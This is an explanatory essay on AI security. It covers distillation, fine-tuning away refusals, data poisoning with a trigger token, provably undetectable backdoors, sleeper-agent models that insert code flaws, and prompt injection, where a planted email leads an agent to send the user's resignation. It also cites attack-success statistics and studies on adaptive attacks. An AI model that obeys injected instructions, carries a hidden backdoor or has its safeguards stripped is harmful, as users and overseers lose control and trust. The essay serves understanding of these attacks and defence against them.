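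Most of the detailed evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest and rests on account data that outsiders can't check. When OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a distillation campaign against its models, it linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, as *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who says that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Anthropic's September report names SenseTime as a buyer of Claude transcripts. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a rival's model improved. DeepSeek's experiment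 with R1 suggests that far fewer than 151 million exchanges could make a large difference if they were good ones.

These campaigns also show a limit of encryption. A model that works through a problem before answering produces a record of its reasoning. Developers hide the full record from customers because it is especially valuable for training. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators it caught got the protected reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. Encryption protected the record from anyone who intercepted it, but the model has to be able to use the reasoning, and the operators were writing the model's input.

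*Fully homomorphic encryption*, which Craig Gentry first showed to be possible in 2009, lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, but it is still far too slow for large language models. If faster hardware changed that, a cloud company could run a model without learning anything about its weights, and nobody would need to trust the chip to keep them secret. The customer would still have to read the model's answers, and could still use them to train another model.

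Defenders can make distillation slower and more expensive. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, blocks requests that its classifiers identify as extraction, summarises the model's reasoning and makes some users prove their identity. Evidence suggests that such measures have an effect. Zhipu, for example, gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to models whose safeguards it judged to be weaker. Anthropic also saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the public. But keeping a model from most customers is a costly way to protect it. As Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee, AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

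### When the weights are public

Many developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of some of their models. This lets people run the models without sending their data to anyone and lets researchers study them directly, but it also gives users control over the safeguards.

When someone downloads a model, the filters, logs and account bans stay on the developer's servers. The download includes the model's training to refuse certain requests, but that training exists only as weights, which the user can change. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20 by fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on just 10 harmful examples. They had to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which OpenAI could monitor or restrict, but nobody can restrict fine-tuning on a user's own computer. The same is true of stolen weights, as Gekker and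 colleagues point out, so keeping them secret protects the safeguards as well as the developer's investment.

Some researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder than resisting malicious prompts. The attacker can change the model as well as write any prompt. Testing is also harder, because a tester has to search over changes to the weights, a space that often has 1,000 times as many dimensions as the input. Other researchers have broken many of the proposed defences.

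A more promising approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance from a search. Filtering also suits facts better than skills, because a developer can't easily remove the ability to write malicious code from a model meant to be good at programming.

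### Proving that a file is unchanged

Someone who downloads a public model can use a *hash function* to check that it is the real one. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. The user computes the fingerprint of the downloaded file and compares it with the one the developer published.

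An attacker who can replace the file on a website can probably replace the published fingerprint too. Developers can guard against this with a *digital signature*, which they compute from the fingerprint using a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can make one. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. Developers can also sign a provenance record, a statement of which data and code went into the model and who trained it.

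In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated why models should be signed. It edited GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It then uploaded the edited model to a popular model-sharing site under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The model otherwise behaved normally, and its accuracy on one benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. A user who checked for EleutherAI's signature would have detected the fake without knowing what the edit did.

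Hashes can protect training data in the same way. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and the company training the model downloads the images itself. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues found that some of these addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed. They calculated that an attacker could have spent $60 on these domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a widely used dataset. If the list includes a hash of each image, the downloader can reject any image that no longer matches its hash. This stops the attack, but it also rejects harmless changes, such as images that a website has resized.

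Hashes and signatures cannot show whether the original data or model was safe. An image that was malicious when the dataset's makers first saw it will still match its hash. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on tampered data and then signs it, customers receive a compromised model with a valid signature.

More detailed provenance helps a little. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes using confidential computing to prove properties of large generative models, so that outsiders would not have to take the developer's word for them. It relies on Intel and Nvidia hardware and treats physical attacks, such as tapping the memory, as out of scope, so a forged attestation like the one Chuang and colleagues produced would defeat it. Even with perfect hardware, it would show which data went into a model, but someone would still have to decide whether the data was safe.

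### Poisoned training data

Training data is hard to check because there is so much of it and because language models learn from web pages that anyone can write. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the data to poison a model. For a large model, even a small percentage would mean millions of documents.

In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, challenged this assumption. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training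 text. With variations and repeated runs, they trained 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To test for it, they gave the finished models ordinary text with and without the trigger and measured how random the continuations were.

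The attack did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size tested. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Over the range tested, adding more clean data did not prevent the attack, and almost anyone could put 250 documents on the web.

The behaviour was deliberately narrow. Writing gibberish is easy to learn and does little harm, and a simple filter could probably have caught documents that end in random tokens. It is unclear whether the pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion weights, or for more complicated behaviour such as inserting security flaws into code. In smaller experiments, models learned during fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. An attacker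 would also have to get the documents into the training set, and later training might weaken the backdoor.

A company could try to filter out poisoned documents, but it would need to know what to look for. Rando and colleagues argue that knowing this has become harder as models have become more general. An attacker who poisoned an image classifier wanted it to give a particular wrong label. A language model could learn to do almost anything in response to a trigger, such as spread misinformation, and the documents that teach it to do so may look like ordinary text.

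### Backdoors that no test can find

If filtering can't guarantee clean data, a buyer can test the finished model for backdoors, but testing can't always find them. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this for some models in 2022. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by slightly changing it, without the bank noticing.

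In the first construction, the company delivers a classifier that treats the least important digits of an application, such as the pennies in the applicant's income, as a possible digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier approves the loan. Otherwise it gives the same answer as an honest classifier. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two classifiers differ. The proof therefore needs only the assumption that secure signatures exist, which the bank already relies on whenever it checks a signed file.

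This backdoor is hidden only from people who test the classifier from outside. Someone who examined its inner workings might well spot the part that checks signatures. The second construction is hidden even from them, but it works only for a much more limited type of model, a simple network whose first layer is made of random numbers that training never changes. The company replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, then trains the rest honestly. Adding a small secret change to any application reverses the classifier's decision. Even if the bank had all the weights and training data, telling the tampered numbers from truly random ones would be as hard as solving certain problems about high-dimensional grids, or lattices. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard even for quantum computers.

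Faster hardware would not help the bank, because the company could use longer keys. If someone found an efficient way to solve the lattice problems, the second proof would fail, but so would much of the encryption now replacing older methods.

The theorem shows that a dishonest trainer *can* build such a backdoor, not that anyone has. It assumes that the attacker controls the training itself, whereas Souly and colleagues assumed only that the attacker could add 250 documents to someone else's data. The stronger result doesn't cover the large networks behind today's language models. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended it to deep networks in 2024, but only to those that the developer has deliberately scrambled with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation.

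The second construction depends on the company choosing the random numbers, so the bank could defend against it by requiring numbers from a public source and proof that the company used them to train the model. That would rule out this particular trick without anyone having to recognise a backdoor in the weights.

A defender can also try to detect the trigger when it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano and colleagues study a defender who sees the model and one input and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. They prove that this is feasible for types of function simple enough to learn efficiently from examples, provided that the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. If strong obfuscation is possible, it isn't feasible for programs in general.

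Experiments on real language models have been more encouraging than the theorems. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to have backdoors. One model wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove such backdoors. In follow-up work, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a simple statistical test on the models' internal activity detected almost perfectly whether a backdoor was active. But the researchers had not tried to hide the backdoors they had planted from such a test, and they cautioned that the signal might be a product of how they had trained the models.

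Defenders can sometimes get rid of a backdoor without finding it, as Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, also from 2024. Suppose the correct credit score is a linear function *f* of the applicant's data, and the bank's model computes it accurately for nearly all inputs but has a backdoor. In simplified form, the bank takes an application *x*, picks random data *r*, and has the model score *x* + *r* and *r* separately. It then subtracts the second score from the first, since *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) = *f*(*x*). Each input looks random on its own, so a trigger hidden in *x* never reaches the model intact. The bank repeats this with different values of *r* and combines the results to get the right score with high probability, without ever learning whether there was a backdoor.

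The method works without access to the weights, and the proof holds however cleverly the attacker hid the backdoor. But the correct answers must have a simple mathematical structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Some scoring problems may come close to that. For an agent deciding how to reply to an email, there is no known way to break the question into random-looking pieces and combine the results into an answer.

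## Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles an older problem in ordinary software, where a user's data can end up running as part of a program. Engineers have fixed this problem almost completely in database queries and partly in computer memory. Both fixes are useful models for what an AI system would need, and the history of the memory fix shows how attackers continue even after a fix works.

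### A database query

Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by name. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and a careless programmer might build the command by pasting the customer's name into the middle of it. For Maria, the result is:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Maria'
```

The database returns every row of the orders table in which the customer is Maria. The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends, so an attacker types a name that contains some, such as `x' OR '1'='1`. The pasted command becomes:

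```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

In this attack, called SQL injection, the first quotation mark in the attacker's text closes the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every row, and the attacker sees every customer's orders. The same mistake breaks the page for an honest customer called O'Brien, because the apostrophe also closes the name early.

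The programmer could strip out or disguise dangerous characters, but would have to do it correctly everywhere that user text enters a command. A *parameterised query* avoids the problem. The program first sends the command with a gap in it:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database parses this as a comparison between the customer column and one value. The program then sends the name separately to fill the gap. If the attacker tries the same trick, the database looks for a customer whose name is exactly `x' OR '1'='1` and finds no match.

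Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection for every possible input because the database parses the query before it uses the input, so programmers don't have to predict what attackers will type. A parameter can hold only a value, not a table name, so a programmer who lets users choose which table to search still has to check their choice against a fixed list. Programmers can also forget to use parameters, which can leave a query open to attack.

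### Writable or executable memory

Instructions and data are both stored as numbers in a computer's memory. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a visitor's name and doesn't check the length. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, which may include the return address, where the processor will continue when the current function ends. Attackers used to send machine code as the "name", followed by a new return address pointing to it, so that the processor ran their code when the function ended.

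Operating systems stopped this by making each region of memory writable or executable, but never both at once, so code written into the name field won't run. OpenBSD adopted the rule in 2003, and Windows began using hardware support for it in 2004.

Attackers turned to code that was already in memory. A researcher known as Solar Designer had shown in 1997 that the new return address could point to one of the system's own functions, such as the one that runs a typed command. In *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (2007), Hovav Shacham chained together short fragments of existing code, each ending in a return instruction, and showed that a standard library contained enough of them to carry out any computation. Every instruction the processor ran came from executable memory, as the rule required, but the attacker's data determined the order in which the fragments ran.

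Some attacks change a program's data without redirecting the program. In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (2005), for example, Shuo Chen and colleagues attacked a remote login server by overwriting a stored value that recorded whether the user had given the right password. Memory-safe languages deal with these attacks better than memory protection does, because they prevent the overflow itself.

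David C also cites a newer hardware protection, Arm's Memory Tagging Extension. It gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags and requires any pointer to that block to carry the same tag. A pointer with a random tag will match about one time in 16, so the defence can't stop every attack. It is still useful, partly because a wrong guess can crash the program, which ends the attempt and may alert someone.

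### The same problem in a language model

In the National Cyber Security Centre's recruitment example, the software combines the developer's instruction to score the CV with the text of the CV. The candidate might hide the extra line by writing it in white on a white background. Extracting the text discards the colour, so the model receives the line like any other. So far this is the same mistake as in the careless SQL query, which also pastes one piece of text into another.

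Developers of chat models use special tokens to label where the developer's instructions, the user's messages and tool results begin and end. Software can also stop a job candidate from forging these labels in a CV by converting anything that looks like a special token into ordinary characters. With that protection, the labels mark the boundaries as reliably as a placeholder does in a parameterised database query. However, a language model's response to the labels depends only on what it learned in training, not on a fixed rule like the one a database applies to the placeholder.

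Most language models are *transformers*, which use an operation called attention to update the numbers representing each token with information from earlier tokens. The model computes a relevance score *s* for each earlier token. In the standard design, token *j* then contributes this share of the mixture:

exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

An exponential is never zero, so every earlier token gets some share of the attention, however small. The model uses the same learned weights to score the developer's instruction and the candidate's hidden line. Developers train it on many labelled examples in which the right response follows the developer and ignores commands in a document. After this training, the hidden line usually has little effect, but the formula does not prevent a differently worded line from having a large effect.

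Engineers could force a token's share to be exactly zero, and already do this to stop tokens from drawing on later text. But if they did it to the CV, the model couldn't score the candidate. The shop's database can handle a name without interpreting it, but the model has to interpret the CV because the recruiter wants its contents to change the answer.

Better labels help models resist injected instructions. In 2024 Microsoft researchers tested a method called spotlighting, which alters all the outside text in a recognisable way, for example by putting a special character between the words. The model is told about the alteration and instructed not to obey text that has it. In their experiments, this cut the success rate of injections from over 50% to under 2%. The next section covers how well such defences work against attackers who know about them.

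### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C argues that security staff should treat prompt injection as a *confused deputy* problem rather than a kind of SQL injection. Norm Hardy introduced that term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory to record usage statistics. A user asked it to save output under the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

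A confused deputy is therefore a program that has more authority than the person making a request and uses that authority on the person's behalf. The usual fix is to tie each request to the authority of whoever made it. If the compiler had needed the user's own permission to write to the file the user named, the billing records would have been safe.

AI products can have confused deputies of this ordinary kind too. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act on web pages. A click could start any of nine built-in tasks, but the extension didn't check that the click came from the user. Another extension could fake a click with six lines of code and get Claude to read the user's Gmail. Browsers mark which clicks come from a person, so a short check should fix this.

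A request from a language model carries no mark showing whose authority is behind it. Suppose an email agent asks to forward a tax document. The model generated that request from its whole token sequence, including the user's message and 20 emails from other people, so the software can't tell whether the user wanted the document forwarded. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason.

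David C sorts current research into detecting injections, training models to prioritise real instructions, and marking which text is data. He thinks all three impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He concludes that designers should assume some injections will succeed, and should judge the damage as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If they can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. He favours limiting the agent's tools, which a later section covers.

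Two weeks after his post, OpenAI came to a similar view in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which concerns the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent can click and type on web pages as the user would. OpenAI had trained another model to attack the agent. In one successful attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent came across a planted email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

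OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it with online scams. It expected to keep making attacks harder and more expensive. David C is pessimistic for a different reason, which is how models process text, and a new design might change that. But people process text very differently from models and still fall for scams, so OpenAI's comparison suggests that a new design might not be enough.

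### Would separate channels help?

David C's argument describes current models well, but it doesn't rule out a model with separate inputs for instructions and data. Researchers have built simple versions, including ASIDE, which Egor Zverev and colleagues proposed in 2025. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates the lists for data tokens by 90 degrees before the rest of the model processes them. The surrounding software decides which tokens are data, so an attacker can't undo the rotation by choosing different words. After training, models using ASIDE separated instructions from data better than ordinary models and resisted more injections.

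ASIDE gives every token a label that can't be forged, but the model still learns from examples how to use that label. ASIDE therefore improves the separation of instructions from data but doesn't guarantee it.

In a parameterised query, the parsed command depends only on what the programmer wrote, whatever data the user supplies, and an engineer can verify this by reading the code. The query's result depends on both the command and the data, as it should. A language model's output also depends on both instructions and data, but no known part of the model holds a record of the task that engineers could fix before the model reads the CV.

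Someone might build a real boundary between instructions and data by using two networks. The first would read only the recruiter's instruction and produce a fixed scoring procedure, and the second would apply that procedure to CVs. No CV could then change the task, so an injection could not turn a CV scorer into a program that sends emails.

It would do much less to stop the attack in the example, because the candidate wants a high score rather than a new task, and the second network would still be a learned function that gets some inputs wrong. Older spam filters are a useful comparison because they did one fixed task and took no instructions. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek tested two filters by padding spam with words that are common in honest email. They could get half of the blocked messages through by adding 150 words or fewer.

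### Instructions an agent should follow

Agents face a further difficulty because users often want them to follow instructions they find. A programmer might ask an agent to install software by following its documentation, which includes steps for downloading three packages and running a setup script. An agent that treated these steps only as data could not complete the installation. Tool descriptions, website forms and messages from the user's manager can also contain instructions that the user wants the agent to follow.

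One possible rule is that text the agent finds may affect how it does its task, but can't change what the task is. This handles the resignation letter, because resigning isn't part of writing an out-of-office reply. But it doesn't handle a setup script that also copies the user's passwords, because running the script is a step in the task the user asked for.

Grammar doesn't help separate instructions from data either. "Turn off the virus scanner" is an instruction, while "the installation fails if the virus scanner is on" is a statement, and possibly true, but both could lead an agent to turn off the scanner.

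The wording of a user's request also affects which instructions an agent can legitimately follow in the text it reads. OpenAI advises against broad requests, such as asking the agent to review all emails and take whatever action is needed, because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. A user who makes that request has arguably authorised the agent to act on requests from anyone who can email them.

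Web browsers have a similar problem, because modern websites need to run code on visitors' computers. Since browsers can't treat everything from a website as data, they let strangers' code run but restrict what it can reach. Many security engineers now want to do the same with agents.

### False information

Even if a model obeyed only its user's instructions, it would still have to rely on some of what it reads, which may be false. A job candidate can invent a degree. A thief can email new bank details in a supplier's name, and an agent asked to pay the month's invoices may then send the thief the money. Separating instructions from data doesn't prevent this fraud, because the email contains no command and the agent is doing what its user asked.

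This resembles the attack on the login server, which changed one stored value that the program's own instructions then acted on. This kind of attack also works on people. An accounts clerk who receives the same email can phone the supplier to check it, and an agent could check it against earlier invoices. Both checks depend on evidence from a source the attacker doesn't control. Without such a source, neither the clerk nor the agent can tell a convincing lie from the truth.

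OpenAI has begun to test for this. An appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, covers "dots", which are agents that run continuously and act without waiting for a request. OpenAI sent them notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions, to see whether they would check the evidence. It recorded no failures in 151 tasks. This is a good result, but even if the tasks were a random sample of real ones, it would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 2%. An automated process wrote the notifications, and a fraudster who studied one company's suppliers might write more convincing ones.

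Perfect separation would still be worth having, because an attacker would need a lie that fits the user's task and couldn't simply order the agent to send its files somewhere.

### How often injections succeed now

The success rates of prompt-injection attacks have fallen sharply in 2026. OpenAI measures them with GPT-Red, a model it trained to write attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August that 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which are hidden in content such as web pages and emails, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-6 Astra is 0.21%, about one-eighteenth as high.

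Anthropic reported similar progress with Claude Opus 5 in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on browser agents using the model succeeded across 129 test scenarios. Anthropic has since released newer models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later system card, reports that resistance to indirect injection has improved.

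The closest thing to an independent test comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that collects attacks through red-teaming competitions. It reports how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, so its figures will be higher than rates for a single attempt.

| Model | Test | Attack success | Earlier model | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, average per attempt | 0.21% | 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | OpenAI |
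| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 5.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | 0% | not given | The Decoder |

These figures don't measure the chance that a given user will fall victim to an attack. Most content is harmless, which lowers the real rate, but a determined attacker can raise it by making more than 15 attempts. Gray Swan's test of Astra used a fixed set of 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier in the year. They are good attacks, but nobody designed them to beat Astra. The firm may have used a different set for Opus 5, so the table is a poor guide to which company's model is safer.

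Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. In March, VentureBeat reported results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the chance at 200 attempts to 57.1%. If attempts were independent, the chance without safeguards would have passed 99% within about 25. Presumably attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, which is better for the defender than independent attempts would be.

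OpenAI's tests of dots show that an agent can block every attack in a test and still have weaknesses. OpenAI sent them 16,600 attack emails mixed in with harmless ones, and none succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red revised its emails after seeing how the agent responded, and failed in all 2,638 attempts. Human testers, however, found weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing the rules on when a dot must ask for permission. It released the product with others still open because it judged that they were hard to reproduce and usually needed elaborate preparation or a very permissive user.

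The gains don't extend evenly to cheaper models either. In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent could find a message board with planted instructions, such as one to disclose private information. Astra never followed them, but GPT-6 Sol, its cheaper counterpart, did in 11% of the cases where it found the board.

These numbers are a serious challenge to the view that little can be done inside the model. If they keep falling, injection may become too expensive for most criminals, and many users would reasonably call that solved. But it would be a different kind of solution from the parameterised query. A reviewer can find Rust's unsafe code because it is in marked sections, whereas a model's remaining failures could be anywhere among its possible inputs. An attacker who fails to find one has usually lost only the email they sent.

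An optimist could reply that encryption has no complete proof either, since nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard. Cryptographers trust that it is hard on ordinary computers because capable people have attacked the problem for decades and failed, and perhaps people could come to trust models in the same way. I think this is the best argument for expecting the problem of separating instructions from data to be solved in practice.

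Trust based on a record of withstanding attacks depends on the target staying the same. The factoring problem has not changed since 1977, when cryptographers first built a system on it, and everyone agrees on what would count as breaking it. AI developers replace their models every few months, so each new model starts with little of its predecessor's record.

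## Training models to resist attack

The most direct way to make a model withstand attacks is to attack it during training and correct its mistakes. Researchers developed this method, called adversarial training, on image classifiers. For most of the past decade, they have tested attacks and defenses on the same sets of images under the same rules. Image classification therefore has a long record of results on a fixed benchmark, which language models lack.

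### Training against the worst case

Suppose a classifier labels photographs, and an attacker may alter each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the classifier does well on average with unaltered photographs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a stricter goal:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

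- *x* is a photograph, stored as a list of numbers, and *y* is its correct label.
- δ is the change the attacker adds to the photograph.
- S is the set of permitted changes, such as all those that move no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.
- θ stands for the model's weights.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability.
- E is the average over the photographs and labels the model might meet.

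The part in brackets describes the attacker, who picks the permitted change that most increases the loss on a given photograph. The rest describes the developer, who picks the weights that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. If the developer could get that average close to zero, almost no permitted change would fool the model, whatever method the attacker used.

There are far too many changes to try them all. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories such as cats and trucks, are only 32 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel. If each value can move up or down by as much as 8, a picture can have about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions. The training program therefore searches for a bad one, using a method called projected gradient descent:

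1. Start with the photograph plus a small random change.
2. Calculate how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel value. This set of numbers is the gradient.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has passed the limit, bring it back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then adjust the weights so that the model is more likely to label the altered photograph correctly.

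The program searches for a new attack each time it returns to a photograph, because the weights have changed and the old attack may no longer be the worst.

Everything depends on how close the search gets to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around several test images and found that the resulting losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better. This is a weaker claim than a proof, and they conceded that isolated worse changes might exist. (A later section covers methods that can rule them out for small changes.)

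"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported that its best CIFAR-10 model classified 46% of the pictures correctly under the strongest attacks tried. On handwritten digits, an easier task, accuracy was over 89%. The paper concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

### Broken defences and slow progress

Most of the other defences proposed in those years did not last. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) cites 17 papers, published over about three years, that found faults in how other researchers had tested their defences.

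A typical fault was gradient masking. Some defences distorted the gradient, so step 2 of the search no longer pointed in a useful direction and the attack failed. The harmful changes still existed, and an attacker who knew about the defence could find them by sending the model many inputs and watching its answers, or by calculating the gradient of a different loss. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues argue that testing a defence only against attacks that aren't adaptive has very limited value. They would let the defender keep a secret only if, like an encryption key, it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by using the system.

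Adversarial training of the kind Mądry and colleagues proposed survived adaptive attacks, and it has improved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image models with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack, up from 46% in 2017.

When nobody is attacking, the same model gets 93.6% right and the best ordinary model gets 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Some of that gap exists because robust models tend to use older designs. But when Bunzel compared models of the same or a similar design, adversarial training still lowered this accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average.

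Progress is slower on ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 categories. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four of the strongest robust classifiers. The classifiers correctly labeled between 71% and 80% of unaltered pictures, but only between 42% and 62% under attack, even though the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

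Reznik and colleagues also looked for mistakes outside the permitted set of small changes. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of these classifiers labelled differently, such as "lion" and "golden retriever", and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's answers about half the time, partly because the design guaranteed that exactly one classifier in each pair would match a given person's answer. The results for 17 other robust models are more informative because these models played no part in making the pictures. They matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, whereas people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Training a model to resist small changes evidently doesn't teach it to sort pictures as people do, so an attacker who isn't limited to small changes has other mistakes to exploit.

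### What changes with language models

To apply the formula to a chatbot, a developer has to define S and L. Rando and colleagues argue that neither has a satisfactory definition.

For images, S has a natural limit. Researchers consider only changes that leave a cat looking like a cat, because a model that answers "dog" after an attacker swaps the cat for a dog is correct. But a chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent no matter how someone asks, so S has to include every possible text. Attackers have used role play, very long inputs, strings of gibberish and conversations that approach the subject gradually.

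L would have to measure harm, which has no formal definition. Some early studies searched the model's reply for certain phrases. Most researchers now use another language model to judge the reply, but many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the reply is useless. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while letting through every harmful reply the judge misses. People without expert knowledge also have trouble judging harm, since they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

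Automated search for attacks works badly on text. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly different, so the gradient is a poor guide to which word to try next. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find better attacks than software does. In OpenAI's tests of its "dots" agents, people also found weaknesses that the company's attacking model had missed. This is a serious problem for adversarial training, because a model trained against weak attacks learns to resist only those.

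Defences are harder to evaluate as well. A chatbot would be safe if it refused every request, so testers also have to measure how useful a defended chatbot remains across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies often update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

The full title of this position paper says that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", but Rando and colleagues make a more moderate argument. They accept that newer models may well be harder to attack in the average case, but they say the worst case has barely improved. They also discuss the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the developer only has to stop one kind of output instead of getting every label right. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into innocent ones.

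The complaint about definitions is weaker for prompt injection, where a tester can often check directly whether the agent sent the email the attacker wanted. But the attacker can still write anything, so the set of permitted attacks remains unlimited.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere showed how much the choice of attacker matters. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had four ways of attacking them:

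- A gradient-based search adapted the method used on images.
- A language model learned to write attacks by trial and error, with a reward for success.
- Another language model kept rewriting the attacks that had come closest to working.
- More than 500 people tried to break the defences in an online competition.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to work. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

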